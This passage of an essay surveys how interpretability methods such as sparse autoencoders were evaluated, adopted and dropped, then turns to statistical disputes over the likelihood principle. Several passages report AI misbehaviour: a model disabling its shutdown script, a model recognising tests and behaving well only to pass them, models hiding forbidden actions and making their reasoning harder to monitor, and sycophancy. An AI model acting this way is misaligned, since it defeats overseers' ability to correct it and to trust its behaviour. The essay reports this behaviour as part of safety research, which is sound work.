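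Another case favoured the SAE more clearly. One SAE entry seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the dataset's labels turned out to be mislabelled. Logistic regression could also find such errors, but the SAE entry was considerably more accurate on the examples where a panel of three language models rejected the original label.

Kantamneni and colleagues call probing a proxy and do not present their work as a wholesale critique of SAEs. They suggest that even a dictionary of the model's true features might improve probes only slightly. If so, a perfect SAE could fail this test, and failure would be weak evidence that an SAE had missed the model's features. Chanin's finding that sparse probing barely separates good SAEs from mediocre ones strengthens this concern. Kantamneni and colleagues' result is still relevant to someone choosing a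 probe, who has little reason to use an SAE.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods at detecting a concept in a text and at steering a model to include the concept in its answers. The team included Geiger and Potts, who helped develop the rival method DAS. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models and had a language model write 144 training examples per concept, half of which expressed the concept.

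A steering test might ask for travel advice while pushing the model towards baseball. Another language model rates the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept (*c*), follows the instruction (*i*) and reads fluently (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*),

which is 0 if any rating is 0. Sensible travel advice that never mentions baseball therefore scores nothing, and neither does a stream of baseball gibberish.

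For detection, the score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the four layers. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Difference in means takes the average activation for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it. ReFT-r1, the team's method, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

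| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, entry chosen using the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| word counts | – | 0.914 |

In steering, telling the model to include the concept scored more than five times as high as using an SAE. In detection, even an SAE entry chosen using the training examples barely beat a classifier that counts words and never sees the model's activations. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection and among the worst at steering, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other.

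Prompting is a hard baseline for steering to beat, because developers train these models to follow instructions. The comparison is fair for someone who just wants answers about baseball. But Wu and colleagues motivate steering partly by the weaknesses of prompting, such as jailbreaks, in which users get a model to ignore its instructions. *AxBench* does not test steering in those situations, where it might have an advantage.

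The test may also have been unfair to the SAEs, because its concepts came from Neuronpedia's automatic labels for SAE entries. If a label is wrong, the test steers the model toward one concept and checks for another. Kantamneni and colleagues found an entry that picked out places in Italy with a score of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". In a steering test with that label, the entry could make the model talk about Italy and still score 0. Wu and colleagues concede that the limits of automatic labelling explain at least part of the SAEs' poor results.

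### SAEs or their labels?

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out to show that SAEs could perform much better with more suitable labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums on subjects such as cooking, law and sports, where users tag their own posts with topics. For each SAE entry, they measured the fraction of a post's tokens on which it was active, and checked how well a high fraction predicted each tag. They labelled an entry "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others.

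They then discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, kept only entries that scored well on an existing measure of influence over the model's output, and selected the 50 best entry-tag pairs. Finally, they fixed each entry's activation at a chosen value while Gemma 2 9B answered 20 instructions, and had a language model rate the answers as in *AxBench*.

In several cases, the SAEs scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. Prompting was still better overall, but the SAEs nearly matched it on the rating for including the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen had tuned their procedure on one layer of the model, and it also worked on a held-out layer.

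They also tested 100 random entries with the original Neuronpedia labels and got scores close to the poor ones in *AxBench*, which suggests that the improvement did not come from their way of steering. They say that *AxBench* used one steering strength for every entry, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept, so a fixed strength is unlikely to explain the difference.

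Better labels are only part of the explanation. When Jørgensen and Hansen put the original labels back on the entries their procedure had selected, those entries still did better than random ones, so the selection itself helped. The new concepts were also easier, since prompting scored higher on them than on the old ones. LoRA might also have scored higher on the new concepts, but the comparison uses its scores on the original ones.

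The first result measured a whole pipeline, in which a user picks an SAE entry by its automatic label and amplifies it. The reply confirms that this pipeline steers badly. However, some SAE directions steer well once people know what they represent, so *AxBench* does not establish that SAE directions are useless for steering.

The reply is itself limited, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 entries that best matched some tag, whereas Wu and colleagues had to find an entry for every concept on a fixed list. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose entries, their steering scores did not improve. An SAE may have no good entry for the particular concept a researcher needs to steer towards. Labelling entries from tagged posts also requires labelled data, and one of the main attractions of SAEs is that they need none. A researcher who has such data could compute a difference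 in means or train ReFT-r1 directly.

Jørgensen and Hansen do not recommend SAE steering for products because they regard it as controlled damage to the model. They consider it useful in research, where successful steering is evidence that an entry's label is right. They also found that the judge gave some answers a concept rating of 0 even though they matched the target topic, so the judge is another source of error in both studies.

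### Ranking SAEs and circuits

*SAEBench* (2025) compares SAEs on how well they reconstruct activations, how well a language model can describe their entries, and how well they perform on tasks such as sparse probing and removing knowledge from a model. One metric measures feature absorption, in which a specific entry activates in place of a general one. For example, an entry for words that begin with S may fail to activate on "short" because a separate entry for "short" activates instead.

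The ranking of SAE designs in *SAEBench* depends on the metric. Matryoshka SAEs do slightly worse than other designs on the traditional measures of reconstruction and sparsity, but much better at separating concepts from one another. This is a reason not to choose an SAE by reconstruction alone. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, and found that newer designs were slightly better for probing, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Two of *SAEBench*'s metrics, sparse probing and the removal of spurious correlations, are the tests that Chanin found unreliable, so high ranks on them are weak evidence of a better SAE.

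MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of 2025, has two rankings. The first ranks methods for finding circuits by how well their circuits, at different sizes, reproduce the model's behaviour. The best methods in the original comparison either estimated the effect of patching from gradients, as EAP-IG does, or learned which connections to keep. The second ranks methods that locate a variable of a proposed algorithm in the model's activations. DAS came first, and SAE entries did no better than plain neurons. DAS has an advantage here because MIB scores these methods with interchange interventions, which DAS trains on and SAEs do not.

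### What benchmarks do for a field

Potts argues that benchmarks help new ideas gain attention. Without them, he says, researchers follow fashions, and well-known groups get attention whatever they do, while everyone else has to justify every assumption. An outsider whose method tops a benchmark is likely to be heard. He adds that his team built *AxBench* in a few months on a very small budget, so a large laboratory could easily afford to build new benchmarks as its ideas change. Potts has an interest in arguing for benchmarks, since *AxBench* brought his own group attention. He also thinks that most negative results about SAEs had little effect until influential insiders, including Google DeepMind's team, turned away from SAEs.

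Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic worry that fixed metrics would constrain a field that is still working out its goals. Potts partly shares this concern, because benchmarks can encourage people to refine old ideas instead of trying new ones.

A benchmark also tempts people to raise their score by any means available. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that two rival methods did slightly better on ROAR than its own method. The researchers suspected that the rivals did better because their maps were smoother, so they smoothed their own maps, and the gap disappeared. They reported the smoothing openly to explain the gap, but someone who wanted a higher rank could smooth their maps without mentioning it. Readers would then see a better score and reasonably assume that the method had become better at explaining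 the model.

A method that loses a fair comparison on a well-chosen task may still be worth keeping, because it may succeed where the others fail even if it does worse on average. In the trojan survey, people who saw the pictures from all the tools at once did best, though the difference was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues conclude that researchers should aim for a toolbox rather than a single best tool, and that the field should not rely on a single benchmark. In their toolkit comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues tested directly whether a method improves on the tools people already have, and found that SAE probes added nothing on average.

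## What made researchers adopt and drop methods

If formal arguments decide which explanation methods researchers use, researchers should cite those arguments as reasons for their choices. Methods should also gain users after a favourable theorem and lose them after failing a sanity check or a benchmark. But researchers might instead choose a method because it works, because the software is easy to use, because most others use it, because a respected laboratory does, or because a rich laboratory has already paid for the expensive part.

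Many cases fit all of these explanations. SHAP has axioms, a convenient software library and many users, so its success is poor evidence for any one explanation. Surveys and the short, well-documented history of SAEs are more informative.

### What practitioners say

In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project why they chose those methods. Respondents could give several reasons.

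| Reason for choosing the method | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| popular | 47.1% |
| backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% |
| user-friendly for the people receiving the explanation | 23.5% |

Feature attribution was by far the most common choice. It accounted for 24 of the 34 respondents (70.6%), who named 16 different attribution techniques.

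The figure for rigorous backing probably overstates the influence of axioms, because people who trusted a method for its experimental results would have ticked the same box. But a survey of individual motives can't detect the indirect influence of axioms. For example, a theorem might convince a few experts, one of whom writes a software library that thousands of people then use because it is easy and popular.

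Almost a quarter of respondents hadn't checked whether their explanations were correct. Of all respondents, 14.7% hadn't checked but thought their explanations were probably right because they matched expectations, and 8.8% hadn't checked and weren't sure. Not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was one of the two most common difficulties, reported by 44.1%. These respondents are unlikely to have compared methods by their results on sanity checks or benchmarks. Even so, about three quarters of all respondents said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more willing to take part, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

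The sample is small, and only eight more people mentioned ease than mentioned rigour. It is also a poor guide to AI safety, because most respondents were academics and only four had used mechanistic interpretability.

Nine other respondents had used only models simple enough to understand directly, and six of them cited rigorous research. Perhaps the people who care most about rigour avoid explanation methods altogether, as Cynthia Rudin, one of the paper's authors, has long urged, but nine people are too few to be sure.

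### What researchers publish

For the same paper, the team had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024. The model classed 31% as mainly about concept-based explanations (including SAEs), 19% as mainly about mechanistic interpretability, and 18% as mainly about feature attribution. Papers could fit more than one category. Of the 617 papers, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve.

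The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%.

It would be easy to read the 31% as a measure of enthusiasm for SAEs, but the results for individual conferences don't support that.

| Conference | Concept-based | Mechanistic | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2023 | 34% | 8% | 24% |
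| NeurIPS 2023 | 32% | 18% | 18% |
| ICLR 2024 | 28% | 20% | 15% |
| ICML 2024 | 26% | 17% | 25% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 33% | 23% | 11% |
| ICLR 2025 | 34% | 30% | 15% |

A third of the explainability papers at ICML 2023 concerned concepts. The conference took place months before Anthropic published its first SAE results for language models, so most of those papers must have been about something other than SAEs. The share for mechanistic interpretability grew, though its initial 8% represents only three papers. The share for attribution shows no steady decline, even five or more years after Adebayo and colleagues published their sanity checks.

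In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) measured how much interpretability research influences the rest of natural language processing. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers around two leading conferences and surveyed 138 people. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 28 were not "highly influenced" by any interpretability paper, according to the search engine Semantic Scholar's automatic citation labels.

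In a survey by Mosbach and colleagues, 60% of respondents who did not work on interpretability said that it gave them research ideas, and 65% said that it had changed how they thought about what models can and cannot do. Mosbach and colleagues also found that many influential interpretability papers offered new metaphors, such as the "residual stream". A metaphor can spread because it helps people think, without scoring well on a benchmark or satisfying an axiom.

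The citation graph leaves out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Anthropic's website, where safety researchers published much of their work on SAEs. Finding out why they took up SAEs and then lost interest requires reading what they wrote at the time.

### How SAEs became the default

Christopher Potts, who co-wrote *AxBench*, points out that a method called SPINE applied sparse autoencoders to word vectors in 2017, and that other researchers had proposed them years before that. He thinks these early contributions deserve much more credit.

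In May 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model in which researchers had amplified SAE features related to the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought the bridge into all its answers. Potts regards the release as the moment the field committed to SAEs. For the next ten months, he says, people who talked about mechanistic interpretability often meant only SAEs, and he kept meeting junior researchers who thought no other approach was conceivable. In August 2024 he publicly called the convergence premature, arguing that no record of empirical success justified it.

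Researchers adopted SAEs because of a hypothesis, not because a theorem had singled them out. They hoped that if models store concepts as overlapping directions, a good enough dictionary might separate them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team recalls taking up SAEs as a possible route to an interpretable representation of any activation. That hope was not evidence that SAEs had succeeded, and as Potts notes, the demonstration did not compare them with simply prompting the model to talk about the bridge.

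Authority and money probably mattered too. SPINE and Golden Gate Claude relied on much the same idea, but only Golden Gate Claude came from a leading laboratory with a famous model to demonstrate it on. The comparison is imperfect, since there were no large language models to interpret when SPINE appeared in 2017. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study their basic science. The team then trained Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's open models, with more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Potts estimates that repeating the training alone would cost between $210,000 and $350,000.

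A large laboratory spent more than most university groups could afford on SAEs that anyone could then download and use. Releasing them publicly also made SAEs easier to criticise, because *AxBench* took its test concepts from public labels for SAE entries.

Eventually people treated a method's popularity as evidence for it. The self-described outsider who started the LessWrong thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* doubted the bad news about SAEs because half of mechanistic interpretability was work on them, and it seemed unlikely that so many talented people were wrong. This is reasonable if those people reached their conclusions independently, but their number adds little evidence if most of them were following the same demonstration.

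### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment in which they had expected SAEs to outperform other methods. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the detector's training data.

Researchers had a plausible reason to be optimistic about SAE probes. Suppose harmful prompts in the training data happen to end in a bracket more often than harmless ones. An ordinary linear probe can give some weight to brackets, along with thousands of other minor clues, and will then make mistakes on data where the pattern doesn't hold. A probe limited to a few SAE entries should have to rely on the most important concepts, such as danger or violence.

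The team trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 examples, using activations from Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on 3,850 examples from other sources. The test set included some harmful prompts with unfamiliar jailbreaks and some harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as requests to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. A probe using a single SAE entry could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 entries could, and it did well on further prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new kinds. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

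Another test showed that the SAEs were losing relevant information. The team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered the probes' score by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt, but by 0.048 on new kinds.

The SAEs helped the team find a flaw in the data. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other flaws before running the comparison. The corrections also helped the linear probe, which might have learned the flaws and done worse without the SAEs.

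Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even a perfect sparse autoencoder (SAE) should beat simpler methods at detecting harmful intent. "Harmful intent" might not be one of the model's own concepts, or the SAE might represent misleading clues as neatly as relevant ones. They called their results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", but gave SAE research a lower priority because other projects had also found failures in probing, unlearning and steering, while the clear successes were mostly in niche or contrived settings. They argued that if SAEs were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find compelling tasks where they beat simpler methods.

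The failures together are a stronger argument than any one of them alone. A single failure may only mean that the task was badly suited to SAEs, but this explanation becomes less convincing as researchers try more tasks, especially ones they chose because they expected SAEs to do well. In their modest conclusion, Smith and colleagues kept SAEs for exploring data and puzzling behaviour, but said that the field had probably over-invested in them.

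### The turn to proxy tasks

In 2024, the Google DeepMind team judged SAEs mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active entries. New designs kept improving the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, but nobody could say what a lower but nonzero error meant for understanding a model. By December 2025, the team described its focus on this measure as a significant tactical error and believed it had learned far more from testing SAEs on tasks.

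The team also gave up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. It was disappointed by progress towards that goal, including its own, and existing techniques worked poorly on the large models, long chains of reasoning and autonomous agents that now mattered most. Newer models had also begun to show behaviour worth studying for its own sake, such as recognising when they were being tested.

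Under its new procedure, the team starts with a goal that would help with future models, such as stopping them from behaving differently when tested. It then picks a proxy task on a current model and tries the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they ended the investigation without examining its activations.

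The team's main example comes from Anthropic, a rival laboratory. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team there built a steering vector for this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

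Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than the steering vector, which came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Researchers had spent years on SAEs, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions for concepts. Google DeepMind's researchers say that in 2024 they would have expected SAEs to help with steering against such an abstract concept.

The vector might have represented ideas related to misbehaviour as well as awareness of being tested. If so, subtracting it could have caused misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened but considers it an important possibility to check.

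Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The Google DeepMind team also concedes that it may be giving up some unpredictable breakthroughs. One reader of its post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, especially within ten years. The team replied that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but that too many already do.

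### Did the critics matter?

Potts argues that most of the negative evaluations of SAEs had little effect until influential insiders began to criticise SAEs, and that opinion then changed irrationally fast. He compares the reaction to learning that jigsaws are good only for cutting curves and deciding that carpentry is useless. Potts is one of the outside critics and helped develop DAS, a competing method, so he has a stake in this account.

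The documents partly contradict him, because outside criticism evidently reached the insiders. Smith and colleagues cite *AxBench* among the outside results that changed their minds, and say their own experiment would not have been enough. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thanks Potts among the people who made its points earlier and influenced the team.

It is also unclear who counted as an outsider. The probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which Smith and colleagues also cite, was written with Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. In a blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say that promising results for SAEs repeatedly misled them until they looked harder for a strong baseline, and that they "really wanted SAEs to win".

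Readers who waited for the insiders were deferring to authority, but that wasn't necessarily irrational. Someone who can't repeat an experiment may reasonably give more weight to negative results from people who hoped for positive ones than to negative results from the inventors of a rival method.

*AxBench* appeared in January 2025, the probing study in February and Google DeepMind's announcement in March. Opinion may have changed because the announcement came from insiders, or because it was the third discouraging result in three months, but the dates are too close together to tell which.

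Korznikov and colleagues published their comparison with partly frozen SAEs in 2026, so it can't have caused a loss of interest that began in 2025. Smith and colleagues cite results that measure usefulness against simple baselines. Benchmarks are therefore more likely than axioms or null models to have influenced this decision.

The decline was also incomplete. According to Potts, Anthropic seemed to move from SAEs to two related methods, transcoders and crosscoders, in March 2025. Like an SAE, a transcoder has a large dictionary with few active entries, but it learns to reproduce a model component's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. Smith and colleagues doubted that these related methods would transform the field either.

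### What laboratories use now

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Potts could not point to a success story for interpretability in AI safety. He gave the example of GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, without analysing circuits or activations.

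In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has moved over the past year from a long-term plan to understand models completely towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so.

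These are arguments from need. They explain why a laboratory would want to read activations, but they don't favour any particular tool for doing so. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, sort most of today's tools into three groups:

- learned features, from SAEs and transcoders;
- directions in the residual stream, which include probes and steering vectors;
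- separate models that describe activations in words.

Anthropic now uses the descriptions in words in its pre-release audits, as the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 shows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give several reasons to use them. In three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training, including, for example, a user's occupation when the context implied it. On a benchmark where an AI agent must work out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without seeing the data that had misaligned it. The researchers also stress that the output is convenient because anyone can read it.

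Convenience was also the most common reason in the survey of practitioners. It carries a risk here because a fluent sentence about what a model believes is more persuasive than a list of SAE entries, whether or not the sentence is true. The training does not directly reward truth, so researchers deciding whether to trust a description have to rely on the benchmark and on confirming important findings by other methods.

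SAEs also remain in use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called them "a valuable tool". Much of the evidence about current practice comes from Anthropic, which builds the tools, uses them and decides which results to publish. It is good evidence of what the company's researchers rely on, but weaker evidence of how well the tools work.

### Back to neurons

Most recently, researchers have turned back to individual neurons, which they had abandoned before SAEs on the basis of a few striking observations. One famous neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Superposition seemed to explain why, and it implied that researchers needed something like an SAE to separate the concepts.

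In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model used in much of their early work. Cammarata attributes this to the model's architecture and to weak tools for studying it. With later improvements to the architecture, and the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata, who once accepted the standard view, offers this explanation as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers adopted SAEs largely to solve a problem that was smaller than they believed.

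Researchers have reported similar findings for language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computation as SAE entries. Arora and Wu had also worked on *AxBench*.

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, asked what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about password cracking and one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the word "John", first for the program John the Ripper and then for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still add one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

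Neurons are convenient because they come with the model and need no further training or labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that steering open-weight models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Researchers who have labels therefore still have good reason to train a probe.

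These results come from open-weight models, so they don't show that Anthropic now relies on neurons to audit Claude. But researchers are arguing for neurons differently from how they argued for SAEs. Golden Gate Claude attracted many researchers to SAEs without a comparison even to prompting. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, includes a comparison with random directions, and Shone and Dunlap tested neurons against keyword search from the start.

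## Three method disputes in statistics

Researchers began training SAEs on language models only around 2023, so it is too early to tell which arguments about them will have lasting effects. Statistics and its applications have older disputes of the same kinds. In 1962 Allan Birnbaum started from two axioms that many users of p-values accepted and derived a principle that would rule out p-values. In 1986 LaLonde tested economists' methods against a known answer, and in 2009 neuroscientists ran a standard brain-imaging analysis on a dead salmon.

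### An axiomatic case against p-values

A p-value is the probability, if some hypothesis is true, of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed. It therefore depends on results that could have occurred but didn't. Under the likelihood principle, those results are irrelevant, because all the evidence about an unknown quantity θ lies in the likelihood function, which gives the probability of the observed data for each value of θ. Two results with proportional likelihood functions are then equivalent evidence about θ.

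Suppose Anna and Ben want to know whether a coin is fair or favours heads, and θ is its probability of heads. Anna decides to toss it 12 times. Ben decides to toss it until he gets his third tail, which happens on the twelfth toss. Both end up with nine heads and three tails. Their likelihood functions are

Anna: 220 θ⁹(1 − θ)³  Ben: 55 θ⁹(1 − θ)³.

Anna's number is larger because her tails can fall anywhere, while Ben's last toss has to be a tail. Her likelihood is four times his for every θ, so under the likelihood principle they have the same evidence.

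Their p-values differ, though. Anna's is the probability of nine or more heads in 12 tosses of a fair coin, which is 299/4,096, or 0.073. Ben's is the probability of nine or more heads before the third tail. This happens if the first 11 tosses include at most two tails, which has probability 67/2,048, or 0.033. At the conventional 5% threshold, Ben rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair and Anna doesn't.

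A Bayesian starts with a prior probability for each value of θ, multiplies it by the likelihood and rescales the products to sum to 1. The rescaling cancels the constants 220 and 55. If all values of θ were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the coin favours heads is 95.4% in both cases.

Frequentists, who judge methods by how they perform over repeated use, could simply reject the likelihood principle. Birnbaum's theorem made this harder by deriving it from two principles that appealed to many of them:

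- weak conditionality: if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, the result is the same evidence as if that experiment had been the only option;
- sufficiency: if two results of one experiment agree on a summary that keeps all the information about θ, they are equivalent evidence.

In *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle*, Gandenberger illustrates weak conditionality with thermometers. John always uses a precise one. His colleague wins an equally precise one in a coin toss, but would have had to use a less precise one after losing. They get the same reading from identical samples. Without weak conditionality, John could claim that only his own result is significant, because his colleague might have used the less precise thermometer.

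To see how the proof works, imagine that someone tosses a separate, fair coin to choose between Anna's design and Ben's. Evans (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, sets out three steps, which here become:

1. By conditionality, Anna's result in this larger experiment is equivalent to her result on its own.
2. If we know only that one of them got nine heads and three tails, the probability that it was Anna is 220/(220 + 55) = 4/5, whatever θ is. Learning who it was therefore tells us nothing more about θ. By sufficiency, the two results are equivalent within the larger experiment.
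3. By conditionality, Ben's result in the larger experiment is equivalent to his result on its own.

Anna's evidence is therefore equivalent to Ben's. The same steps work for any two results with proportional likelihoods.

### Replies to the proof

Evans, Fraser and Monette objected in 1986 that the proof's two principles conflict, because sufficiency discards the record of which experiment took place and conditionality relies on that record. They also derived the likelihood principle from a stronger form of conditionality, without using sufficiency. The stronger form allows statisticians to condition on any ancillary statistic, meaning any part of the data whose distribution doesn't depend on θ, even if no coin toss decided which experiment to run.

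Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, blames a known flaw in this strong form. An example of his shows the problem. An experiment produces a pair of numbers with these probabilities:

| | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 |
| θ = 2 | 1/12 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 3/12 |

Both numbers are ancillary because each has the same distribution under both values of θ. Someone who observes (1, 1) would estimate that θ = 1, because that result is twice as likely under 1 as under the other value. If θ is 1, this method of estimating is right half the time among pairs whose first number is 1, but only a third of the time among pairs whose second number is 1. Conditionality links the observation to both groups. Chaining these links means treating the groups as equivalent evidence, which a frequentist has good reason to resist.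 Evans concludes that Birnbaum's theorem leaves out the premise that anyone who accepts the direct equivalences must also accept every equivalence reached by chaining them.

Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, reply that the premise doesn't have to be assumed separately, because Birnbaum wrote evidence as a function that assigns one value to each result, and if *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*. They add that sufficiency is still needed if one assumes only the weak, coin-toss form of conditionality.

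The logic of the theorem is no longer in doubt. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, checked a version for finite experiments in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. With the strong form of conditionality, four steps are enough to connect any two results with proportional likelihoods. Whether conditionality should be an equality is still open. Some statisticians think that conditioning refines the evidence instead of preserving it, in which case the first step is not justified.

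Mayo (2014) raises a different objection to the proof in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*. Once we know that Anna's design was used, under conditionality we should calculate with her design and not with the larger experiment. In the larger experiment, both results would have a p-value of about 0.053, the average of 0.073 and 0.033. Mayo argues that a frequentist can accept that these two p-values are equal, as sufficiency requires, and still report 0.073 for Anna and 0.033 for Ben.

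Peña and Berger answer that Mayo's argument changes the sufficiency principle. Mayo's version applies to the output of a calculation, whereas Birnbaum's applies to the conclusion someone finally draws. Under Birnbaum's version, reporting different conclusions for two equivalent results of the larger experiment violates sufficiency. Both arguments are valid for their own definitions, so a frequentist can avoid the theorem's conclusion by adopting Mayo's definition, but must then give up a principle that Birnbaum's readers had found obvious.

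Mayo also gives an example that shows why frequentists want to avoid the likelihood principle. A researcher keeps taking measurements until their average is 1.96 standard errors above zero, then stops and reports a significant result. Even if the true value is zero, this will eventually happen with probability 1. Under the likelihood principle, a researcher who stops this way after 169 measurements has the same evidence as one who planned 169 from the start and got the same average. The statistician David Cox thought this example was enough to refute the principle. James Berger and Robert Wolpert, who defended the principle in a well-known monograph, thought it showed what was wrong with significance tests.

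Gandenberger accepts the likelihood principle and offers a new proof that avoids the most common objections to Birnbaum's premises, but he doesn't think it rules out p-values. The principle is about evidence, so ruling them out requires a further premise, that a method should never give different outputs for equivalent evidence. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who pioneered frequentist testing, could reject this premise because they justified tests as decision rules with low long-run error rates. Bayesians also break the principle in practice, for example when they choose a prior that depends on the design of the experiment. Birnbaum himself continued to favour frequentist methods.

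### Why most scientists did not become Bayesians

Bayesians had a second axiomatic argument, based on coherence. Roughly, people whose preferences among gambles satisfy certain rules must act as if they had prior probabilities and updated them by Bayes's theorem. Efron (1986), in *Why Isn't Everyone a Bayesian?*, asked why most scientists analysed their data in other ways.

His reasons were largely practical. R. A. Fisher's methods gave answers easily and almost automatically. Frequentists paid more attention to building a model before drawing conclusions, and they could split off part of a complicated problem and solve it separately. Their methods also seemed more objective. Efron thought that Bayesians could overcome all these obstacles with enough work. Dennis Lindley, a leading Bayesian, replied that most statisticians had only seen "a parody of the Bayesian argument", according to the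 blog post *The Efron transition?* (2017). This is a fair defence of the theory, but it also suggests that the axioms had not reached the statisticians they were meant to convince.

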